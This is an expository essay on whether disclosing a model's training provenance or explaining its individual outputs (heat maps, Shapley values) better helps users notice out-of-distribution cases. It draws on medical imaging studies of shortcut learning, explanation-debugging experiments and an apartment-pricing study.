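# Provenance Disclosure and Output Explanation as Ways to Calibrate User Trust in AI

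## Two kinds of disclosure and the problem of unfamiliar cases

Provenance disclosure gives users information about how developers trained and validated an AI model, including the sites, equipment, people and years involved and any known gaps. Output explanation gives them information about why the model produced a particular answer. Advocates of both hope that users will trust the model more when it is likely to be right and less when it isn't. Getting users to trust it less when they should is harder, because a model that gets nine in ten cases right on data like its training data can do much worse on a different kind of case, and its answer may look just as confident. The practical question is which of the two helps users notice such cases, rather than making them more trusting or more suspicious of everything the model produces.

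A skin-cancer model illustrates both kinds of disclosure. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed members of the British public the outputs of a network that scores pictures of skin lesions for melanoma. A provenance disclosure for this network would include the fact that its training pictures came from the ISIC Challenge, a public collection, and covered only melanomas and nevi (ordinary moles). Anyone with a picture of another kind of lesion could infer that the network has no category for it. The output explanation is a heat map laid over each picture to mark the regions that most influenced the score. The heat map differs for every picture and contains no information about the training pictures.

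Output explanation is also called "mechanistic explanation". The term refers to explaining individual outputs and has little to do with mechanistic interpretability, the research that reverse-engineers a network's internals. Heat maps suit images. For data in columns, such as age or blood pressure, a common method is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for the output. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most popular versions, the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. The method adds a feature to every possible subset of the other features and takes a weighted average of how much the prediction changes. The shares sum to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction.

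### How a case comes to be unfamiliar

Let X stand for the input, such as a scan, and Y for the right answer, such as whether the patient has the disease. Mougan and colleagues call new data out of distribution if X comes from a different probability distribution than it did in training. This definition applies to whole datasets, but a doctor sees one patient at a time. For her, a case is out of distribution if it differs from the training data in ways that can make the model's tested accuracy a poor guide to its reliability on that case. The training range is the region of inputs and conditions that the training data cover well.

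In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between the training data and the clinic, while P(Y|X), the chance of each answer given the input, stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) traces it to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patients. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) imagine a brain-tumour model developed with a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used in hospitals with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a finding by Daneshjou and colleagues that dermatology models did worse on darker skin. Further training on suitable images narrowed the gap, so missing data was probably part of the cause.

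This kind of change is not always harmful. Castro and colleagues explain that a model that fits its data well should still work on a new mix of patients if the training data included patients of each type. There is no guarantee that it will work for types missing from the training data.

Prevalence shift is a change in how common the condition is, P(Y), while sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. A change of site can cause it. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* compares test cases from Duke University, where 36 of 78 were malignant, with cases from Emory University, where 27 of 103 were. In a third dataset, from the firm iCAD, 447 of 449 were malignant. Suppose a hypothetical model catches 90% of cancers and clears 90% of benign masses at every site. When it calls a mass malignant, it will be right 89% of the time at Duke but only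 76% of the time at Emory, because a smaller share of the Emory cases are malignant.

Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, so the move between sites changed both the inputs and the frequency of cancer. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds of shift occur together more often than not.

The correct answer for a given input can also change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on data from before the vaccines to predict deaths from COVID-19. After vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate the risk. A patient's scan might be identical to one from 2020 even though the patient's outlook is different. Castro and colleagues describe another case, in which two hospitals grade the same image by different rules.

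Diagnostic algorithms often lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on a dataset closer to the variety of a real clinic. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% lost accuracy on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means that every sick patient is ranked above every healthy one. About a fifth lost no accuracy, so the fact that a case comes from an unfamiliar source does not by itself mean that the output is wrong.

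A model's outputs can show little sign that it is being used on unfamiliar cases. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tested software that looks for shifts in batches of cases. When the software compared only the model's outputs, it caught fewer than 5% of changes in the mix of male and female patients on chest X-rays. On mammograms from 250 exams, it caught a quarter of the changes in scanner, while nearly all the methods that compared image features caught at least 80%. Some of the missed shifts may have been harmless. Still, if a program with hundreds of outputs can miss a change of scanner, a doctor with one output has very little evidence of a shift unless someone gives her more information.

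### Trust, reliance and the detection gap

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the model is to be right on the case at hand. The corresponding behaviour is called appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on this behaviour and adopts a definition in which a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Overreliance is following the model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. People may rely on a system because they trust it, but also to save time or effort.

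These definitions are awkward because the user doesn't know, when she decides, whether the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right on 90% of familiar cases and she is right less often by herself. The sensible policy is to follow it on all of them, even though she will then be wrong on one in ten. The usual definition counts those errors as overreliance, although her policy was right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a related objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which is that the usual definition doesn't separate a user's beliefs about how often the AI is right from her judgement about whether to follow it on a given case.

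Whether a case is familiar, on the other hand, is something she could in principle find out beforehand. That suggests measuring detection directly, alongside overreliance:

Detection gap = P(follow | familiar case) − P(follow | unfamiliar case)

Overreliance = P(follow | model wrong)

Experimenters need both familiar and unfamiliar cases to compute the gap, but for a long time experiments rarely included both. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) observed in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that researchers typically split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Their own experiments added test cases from outside the training distribution.

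A typical trust questionnaire can't measure the detection gap, because it yields a single score for the whole system and the gap is a difference between two kinds of case. Two users can both circle 5 out of 7 even though one follows the model in every case and the other disregards it whenever a case looks strange.

Ratings don't reliably predict even how much people rely on an AI overall. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had undergraduates discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and the students saw the right answer after each conversation. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still came round to its answer on the fifth question 61% of the time. The researchers had picked a fifth question on which each student felt unsure, so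 the students had little knowledge of their own to rely on, but the low rating would not have predicted the 61%. Interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) suggest one reason ratings and reliance can differ. Students who thought AI was "terrible at math" used it at two in the morning because nothing else was available.

### A hundred cases

A hypothetical example shows why the detection gap matters more than the general level of trust. The model is right on 90% of 80 familiar cases and 55% of 20 unfamiliar ones. The user alone is right on 75% of both kinds. On each case, she either follows the model or gives her own answer.

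| What the user does | Correct out of 100 | Detection gap | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 83 | 0 | 100% |
| Follows it on a random half of cases | 79 | 0 | 50% |
| Follows it on familiar cases only | 87 | 100 points | 47% |
| Never follows it | 75 | 0 | 0% |

Compared with always following the model, following it on a random subset of cases gives the user four fewer correct answers in a hundred, and picking out the unfamiliar cases gives her four more. These last two strategies differ by eight correct answers but by only three points on overreliance. The user who ignores the model has the lowest overreliance and the fewest correct answers. An experiment that reports only a fall in overreliance may therefore have found a disclosure that makes people trust the model less in general.

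Real users will detect imperfectly. Let h be the share of unfamiliar cases on which the user sets the model aside, and f the share of familiar cases on which she does so. Each unfamiliar case set aside gains 0.20 of a correct answer on average, since she is right 75% of the time and the model 55%. Each familiar one loses 0.15. With 20 cases of the first sort and 80 of the second,

correct answers = 83 + 4h − 12f

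so a disclosure pays only if h is more than three times f. A user whom it scares off 10% of the familiar cases has to catch over 30% of the unfamiliar ones just to break even.

The result depends on how many cases are unfamiliar. If more than about 43 of the 100 were, the model's overall accuracy would fall below the user's 75%, and the user would do better to always ignore the model than to always follow it. Following it only on familiar cases would still be better than either.

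Guo and colleagues draw the same distinction more generally, between reliance loss and discrimination loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. Two users who each follow the model on 80 of the invented cases rely on it equally often. If one picks her 80 at random, she gets 81.4 right on average. If the other picks the 80 familiar cases, she gets 87, and the whole difference is discrimination loss.

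Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss), and explanations made no significant difference to either kind of loss. In a second reanalysis, of a study on spotting fake hotel reviews, participants who were told the model's accuracy had less discrimination loss than participants who saw the words that influenced it shaded. Stated accuracy is closer to provenance disclosure than to output explanation, so this result mildly favours provenance disclosure. The evidence is weak, because the AI beat the humans so consistently on the hotel reviews that they had little to gain from choosing when to follow it, and because neither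 reanalysis separated familiar from unfamiliar cases.

Using the invented numbers, suppose there are two possible answers and a user who never looks at the model makes her mistakes independently of it. She will agree with the model on 70% of familiar cases and 52.5% of unfamiliar ones, because the model is wrong more often on unfamiliar cases. An experimenter could mistake this 17.5-point gap for evidence that she detects when the model is unreliable. It helps to compare users who got a disclosure with users who didn't, and to record each user's answer before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of their 22 studies. Guo and colleagues also count reliance only where the user's first answer differs from the AI's.

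### What the user has to do

For a provenance disclosure to change a decision, the user has to read it, remember it when a relevant patient arrives, possibly months later, compare the patient with what she remembers, and give the output less weight as a result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each step independently succeeds 80% of the time. All four then succeed in 41% of unfamiliar cases. By the formula above, this adds 1.6 correct answers per hundred, and false alarms in 14% of familiar cases would cancel that gain.

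Of the four steps, comparison seems the most likely to fail. A dermatologist can see a patient's skin tone, but a radiologist may not know which scanner produced an image, and nobody can tell from a single patient that a disease has become rarer. Sometimes the information needed for a comparison is unavailable. iCAD does not report its patients' race, so nobody can check a new patient against its data by race. With a case-level warning, software would make the comparison and tell the user when a case lies outside the training range.

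An output explanation arrives with the case and requires fewer steps from the user. She has to look at it, see that something is off, and infer that the output is unsafe. But she can only see that something is off if she knows what a normal explanation looks like. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two features. In the training data the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the attributions change. For a new case with values 1.4 and 0.7, the first feature's attribution is +0.9 and the second's is −0.8, whereas in training neither went beyond 0.5 in either direction. A user who has never seen the normal range will find these values unremarkable. Mougan and colleagues detect such changes with a program that compares the explanations for a whole new dataset with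 those for familiar data, so the explanations do contain the information, but extracting it took a comparison across many of them.

Guo and colleagues give a more theoretical reason to doubt explanations. An explanation only reprocesses the input and the AI's recommendation, so it would teach nothing to a perfectly rational user who already had both and knew how they relate to the truth. Real users don't know how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth, and Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should supply some of that knowledge. Provenance disclosure at least provides that kind of information. One objection is that real users are not perfectly rational, so an explanation such as a heat map may do some processing they would never have managed alone.

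Each kind of disclosure can also miss problems, however carefully users read it. A heat map on a chest scan could mark the same patches of lung before and after COVID-19 vaccines became available, whereas the dates of the training data would alert a careful reader that the model was trained only on scans taken before the vaccines. Conversely, a full list of training hospitals may not reveal that the model relies on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A heat map might reveal such a shortcut by highlighting, for example, a hospital's own marker on its X-rays.

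Both routes require the user to act on what she notices, and she may fail to do so. In the experiments where Jones and colleagues gave no feedback, students resisted the chatbot's false claims more often than its true ones in the early rounds, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But by the last round, they followed a chatbot that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suspect that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

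## A pneumonia detector tested at another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) asked whether a network that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays from one hospital can also do so on X-rays from another. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this with a radiology network. They rebuilt CheXNet, a pneumonia detector whose published accuracy was measured on X-rays from the same collection as its training data, and trained versions of it on X-rays from different hospitals.

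The X-rays came from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but on only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Part of this difference was real, because most of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's were all of outpatients. Another part probably came from labelling, because Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

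Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both, and used Indiana's X-rays only for testing. They measured AUC, the chance that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

| Training data | New patients, same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
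| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The two single-hospital networks did significantly worse at each other's hospitals. Their smaller drops in performance in Indiana may have been due to chance, since the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia.

The third network's 0.931 is misleading because it makes the network look both the most accurate and the most fragile. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the networks trained on only one hospital. The higher combined score came from comparing patients across hospitals. If the test patients had pneumonia at the same rates as the full dataset, then in about 73% of the pairs that make up the AUC, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A model that recognises only the hospital gets all of those pairs right. Zech and colleagues tested a model that ranked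 patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-rays, and it scored 0.861.

Every patient in Indiana comes from the same hospital system, so this shortcut doesn't help there. The network trained on both hospitals still did better there than either of the others, although the ranking is uncertain because there were only 39 cases. Choosing that network would have been right for a buyer in Indiana, but the buyer should not have expected an AUC of 0.931.

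To check that the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups. Each had 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The shortcut raised the accuracy a developer would measure and probably lowered the accuracy an outside hospital would get.

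### How the hospital shows in the picture

A network can only use this shortcut if the X-ray shows which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from the NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues then made heat maps for this second network. The maps highlighted the corners of the image, especially a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Hospitals use different tokens. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when they divided each NIH image into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. They suspected the cause was small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

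These heat maps explain the output of the network that identified hospitals, so they aren't direct evidence that the pneumonia network used the tokens. The evidence that the pneumonia network relied on a shortcut comes mainly from the accuracy figures.

The same problem existed inside Mount Sinai. A network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

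### What a doctor in Indiana could have learned

Suppose a doctor in Indiana uses the network from Mount Sinai. She would learn from a short provenance disclosure that the network's training patients were mostly inpatients and that a third of them had pneumonia. She knows her patients are outpatients who rarely have it, so she should expect many more false alarms. With the threshold set at each site to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, 48% of the X-rays the network flagged at Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.1% in Indiana. Most of this drop is because pneumonia is rarer in Indiana. Even if the network had cleared as large a share of healthy patients there as it did at Mount Sinai, fewer than 2% of the X-rays it flagged would have shown pneumonia.

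That is useful to know before buying the software or acting on its alarms, but it applies equally to all of her patients. The network still ranked Indiana's patients better than chance, and a list of sites and disease rates would not help her identify the X-rays it got wrong.

A heat map would give her something to check on each X-ray. If it highlighted the metal token, she might become suspicious, provided she knew that both tokens and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals. Zech and colleagues knew both facts and had built a network specifically to look for signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. Even for them, a clue such as image compression would be harder to spot, because it is spread over most of the picture and a heat map would not highlight any particular place.

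Later studies found similar shortcuts elsewhere. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study by Badgeley and colleagues in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Heat-map methods have also improved. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put a small white circle on every training picture of sunglasses, then applied a new method to the resulting model. The first map highlighted ordinary features of the sunglasses, but over five rounds of refinement the highlighting moved to the circle. The researchers had added the circle themselves, so, like those at Mount Sinai, they knew what to look for.

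### What a feature attribution contains

Better methods may make shortcuts easier to see. Whether any method can show a user that a case lies outside the training range depends on what goes into an explanation. Many feature attributions split the model's output into shares:

f(x) = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d

Here f(x) is the output for case x, the base value is typically the average output over a set of reference cases, and φᵢ is the share that belongs to feature i, out of d features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the many ways of computing the shares. The Shapley value uses this formula:

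φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the average output minus the base value when the features in S have this patient's values and the other features have values from the reference cases.

This is easier to understand as a procedure. We put the features in a random order, reveal the patient's values one at a time, and credit each change in the expected output to the feature just revealed. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S come before that feature.

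Suppose a model has two inputs, a shadow on the lung and a Mount Sinai marker, and its average output is a 10% risk of pneumonia. The shadow alone raises this to 30%, the marker alone to 40%, and the two together to 80%. If the shadow is added first, it gets 20 points and the marker gets 50. If the marker is added first, it gets 30 points and the shadow gets 40. Averaged over the two orders, the shadow gets 30 points and the marker gets 40, and 10 + 30 + 40 = 80. A doctor who saw these shares would have good reason to distrust the output, because a marker can't cause pneumonia.

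### Same function, different training data

The Shapley formula uses the model's function, the patient and the reference cases. The training data shaped the function but don't appear in the formula. If two developers train on different data but arrive at the same function, their models will get the same explanation for every patient, as long as the reference cases are also the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) requires a good attribution method to give identical attributions to any two networks with equal outputs for all inputs, a property it calls implementation invariance.

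Two developers could each arrive at the rule that a patient's risk is 0.1% times her age, one by training on patients aged 20 to 60 and the other on patients aged 20 to 90. For an 85-year-old, both models predict a risk of 8.5%. If the reference patients have an average age of 50, both explanations start from a base value of 5% and attribute +3.5 points to her age. The explanations are identical even though she is 25 years above the first model's training range and within the second's.

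Only the second developer could check the rule against patients in their eighties. Two models that give the same answer for this patient are equally right or wrong about her, but a user of the first model lacks evidence about how accurate it is at her age and can't get that evidence from the function or from the patient.

Explanations are still useful despite this argument. A hospital marker is a bad reason for a diagnosis whatever the training data were, so a user who sees that the model relied on one can object without knowing anything about the data. Explanations can also give clues about the training data, because in practice two different datasets rarely produce exactly the same function. For example, a strong response to Mount Sinai's marker suggests that the marker predicted pneumonia during training. But a user would need many such clues to work out the training range, and normally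 sees only one explanation at a time.

The reference cases are a more serious difficulty for the argument. Common methods take them from the training data, according to *RelShap* (2026). Suppose both developers do this, and their training patients have average ages of 40 and 55. The base values are now 4% and 5.5%, and the 85-year-old's age gets +4.5 points in one explanation and +3.0 in the other, even though the two models compute the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that, in general, changing the reference data changes the quantity the method estimates. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a model multiplies two features that both equal 1. If both reference values are 0, each feature gets half the credit. If the first reference value is 1 and the second is 0, the second feature gets all the credit.

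So an explanation can depend on the training data. But the 85-year-old's doctor sees only a share of +4.5 points, which doesn't show that the training patients were all 60 or younger. A developer whose patients were aged 0 to 80, with the same average of 40, would get the same number. To interpret it, the doctor would need provenance disclosure that tells her who the reference patients were.

Other methods depend on the data in more complicated ways. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares Shapley values that depend only on how the function responds to its inputs with ones that also depend on how the inputs are related in the data. For models built from decision trees, one popular program computes its averages from how the training cases split at each branch, so two trees with the same function could assign different shares to the inputs if different patients had passed through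 them. All these methods use the data only through averages, which don't show what kinds of cases are missing from the data.

Mougan and colleagues' method, explanation shift, uses explanations to detect unfamiliar data, which might seem to refute the argument. Their detector computes Shapley values for familiar cases that the developers kept out of training and for a batch of new cases. A second, simple model then classifies cases into the two groups using only their Shapley values. If it does no better than chance, the original model is treating the new cases like the familiar ones.

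This can work very well. In one experiment, the model had two inputs that were unrelated in the familiar data and slightly correlated (0.2) in the new data. Testing each input separately on 50,000 cases revealed no change, but the Shapley values had clearly changed. When Mougan and colleagues altered an input unrelated to the right answer, the explanations stayed the same, so the detector avoided a false alarm that a check on the inputs would have raised. They also trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict who commuted for more than 20 minutes, then applied the detector to 2018 data from across the United States. California looked the most familiar and Puerto Rico the least, mainly because of citizenship status.

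The detector works because it has explanations of familiar cases to compare with. It could give different results for the two age models on a group of 85-year-olds, but only because one developer's familiar cases include people of that age and the other's don't. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the detector can't detect when the right answer for a given input changes or predict how much accuracy the model will lose.

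### Shortcuts that users don't suspect

The same-function argument does not show how well people can use heat maps to find shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on pictures of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and its heat maps highlighted the background.

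They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for models that identify dog breeds, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With two of the three kinds of heat map, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on a background shortcut. With the third kind, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the shortcut model's heat maps didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some recommended it anyway. This shortcut is about as easy to spot as any, since everyone knows which part of the picture is the dog.

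In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues used shortcuts closer to the hospital case. They pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained networks to estimate bone age. A network counted as having the shortcut if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

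When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at X-rays that had it, the heat maps usually highlighted it. They compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Maps from networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, but maps from networks that ignored it still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On pictures of dogs, one method's maps matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A bright patch over a hospital marker is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

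If nobody suspects a shortcut, users may only look at images that don't contain it, which leaves nothing to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal unsuspected shortcuts, but their figures are less clear. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four methods produced quite different maps for shortcut and sound networks (similarity of 0.35 to 0.39). *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, a doctor has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

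The 2022 paper also includes a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. Some had a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. Besides heat maps, the researchers tried concept scores, which measure how much the output depends on a concept that somebody names in advance, and a list of the training images that most influenced the output. The median ratings were:

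| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues looked for clear rejection of the shortcut model and found it only among participants who had both the warning and the concept scores. The heat maps did help participants tell the two models apart. People who saw them rated the shortcut model a point lower than the sound one, with or without the warning, while people who saw only the outputs did not. But their median rating for the shortcut model was 3, the middle of the scale, so many of them had doubts but did not reject it.

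The influential training images are an output explanation that depends directly on the training data, so the same-function argument doesn't apply to them. They showed participants part of the model's provenance on each case. But participants who saw them gave both models the same ratings. Without the warning, those ratings were lower than the sound model's rating from people who saw only the outputs. At least in this form, the images seem to have reduced trust without improving detection.

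### Heat maps of unfamiliar images

Even a model without a defect such as a shortcut can have trouble with an unfamiliar image, and Adebayo and colleagues tested this separately in 2020. They made heat maps for small pictures of clothing with several networks. One network had trained on clothing. The others had trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on a large collection of everyday photographs, so the clothing was out of distribution for them. With many of the heat-map methods, their maps still looked like the clothing network's. With the simplest method, the similarity to the clothing network's maps was 0.70 for the digit network and 0.57 for the photograph network.

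The comparison shows that a map can look normal even when the network has never seen anything like the picture, perhaps because the outline of a shoe is visible in almost any map of a shoe. It used maps of the same picture from different networks, so it doesn't show that a model's maps of unfamiliar pictures look like its maps of familiar ones. When the researchers ranked the pixels by importance instead, the rankings from the two kinds of network were almost unrelated for most methods. A program could have found the difference that people would probably miss, which fits the results on explanation shift.

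In the study with 54 people, participants also judged a model on dog breeds it had not trained on. Most refused to recommend it because they could see that the breed names were wrong, and the heat maps played little part. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this result may not carry over to tasks where people have no expertise.

Explanations might still warn users if they became visibly worse on unfamiliar cases. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found some support for this in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, which tested networks on photographs from a wildlife camera location that was absent from training. A standard measure of explanation quality fell by 15% to 25%, depending on the training method. Some maps highlighted tree branches along with the animal even though the network had named the animal correctly, so a user who took the branches as a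 warning would have rejected a correct answer.

For text, the measures often go the other way. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive and then gave it sentences from film reviews. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 96.9 to 86.8. They also measured how well its predictions held up when it saw only the words an explanation picked out. For the best explanation method, this score rose from 0.32 to 0.45, but it also rose for words picked at random, from 0.23 to 0.41. They call such increases misleading. An explanation can seem to account for the output better even though the output has become less reliable.

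### What a list of training sites leaves out

Provenance disclosure has the opposite limitation, because it describes the training data and not what the model learned from them. A disclosure listing the sites, the number of patients from each hospital and the overall pneumonia rate would be the same for all five training groups that Zech and colleagues assembled. Yet one of the resulting networks did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals, while another's AUC was 0.258 lower in Indiana. Stating each hospital's pneumonia rate would have helped a careful reader tell the networks apart, but only if she realised that a difference in rates can create a shortcut.

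A disclosure written before the patient arrives also can't include anything about her. Developers can make it more specific by testing the model under many conditions. For instance, *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a COVID-19 model on 5,893 more recent patients, taking into account the settings used to acquire each image as well as clinical and demographic factors. A doctor would often have to look up the settings for the patient's X-ray to use such results.

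Naming the hospital where a network was trained can falsely reassure even doctors who work there. A doctor in Mount Sinai's emergency department who read that a network had trained at Mount Sinai would reasonably assume that it suited her patients. But if the training images had all come from the wards, they would have been taken on another manufacturer's machines, with black and white reversed.

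## Transparent price models and unusual apartments

A heat map leaves out most of what a network does, so when users miss a mistake, the explanation itself may be at fault. Developers of a small enough model can avoid this problem by showing users the whole model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether that helps. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most of these people had help from a model. The researchers recruited members of the public on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

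The simpler of their two models used this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw these numbers beside the features of every apartment, so they could work out how much each feature added to the price. Others saw a "black box" that showed which two features the model used and the price it predicted, but none of the numbers in between. The larger model, which participants saw in the same two ways, added six features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway.

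With one exception, all four groups got the same predictions. The researchers gave both models the same numbers for bathrooms and floor area, picked apartments on which the two models agreed, and rounded each prediction to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, including the six that the two-feature model did not use. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

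The formula was also a complete and exact account of how the model worked, so if people who could see it missed a mistake, an inaccurate explanation was not the cause. However, the results may not carry over to heat maps and other explanations that developers add to a complex model afterwards.

### Two apartments with too many bathrooms

Participants in the first experiment practised on ten apartments, comparing the model's price and their own with the real one. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The first ten of these were typical, and the last two had an unusual number of bathrooms for their size.

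One of these was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.10 million. It was the only apartment for which the groups saw different predictions. The researchers invented the other apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and both models priced it at about $1.5 million. The formula would have given $816,000 with a single bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. The invented apartment had no sale price, but the researchers were confident that the model's figure was too high.

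Only the three-bathroom apartment comes close to being out of distribution. The two-bathroom apartment was unusual, but it came from the same sales records the researchers used to build the models. Three bathrooms would presumably be normal in a large apartment. The combination of features caused the problem, because the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the apartment's size.

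Participants who could see the formula could also see that bathrooms accounted for $1.05 million of the $1.5 million. The researchers expected this to help them catch the mistake.

### Results on typical apartments

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group who had no model. On the ten typical apartments, the averages were:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error of own estimate |
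|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two features, black box | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, formula | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight features, black box | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the formula made the two-feature model much easier to predict, but not the eight-feature model. The people who saw all eight numbers were the worst of the four groups at guessing what the model would do.

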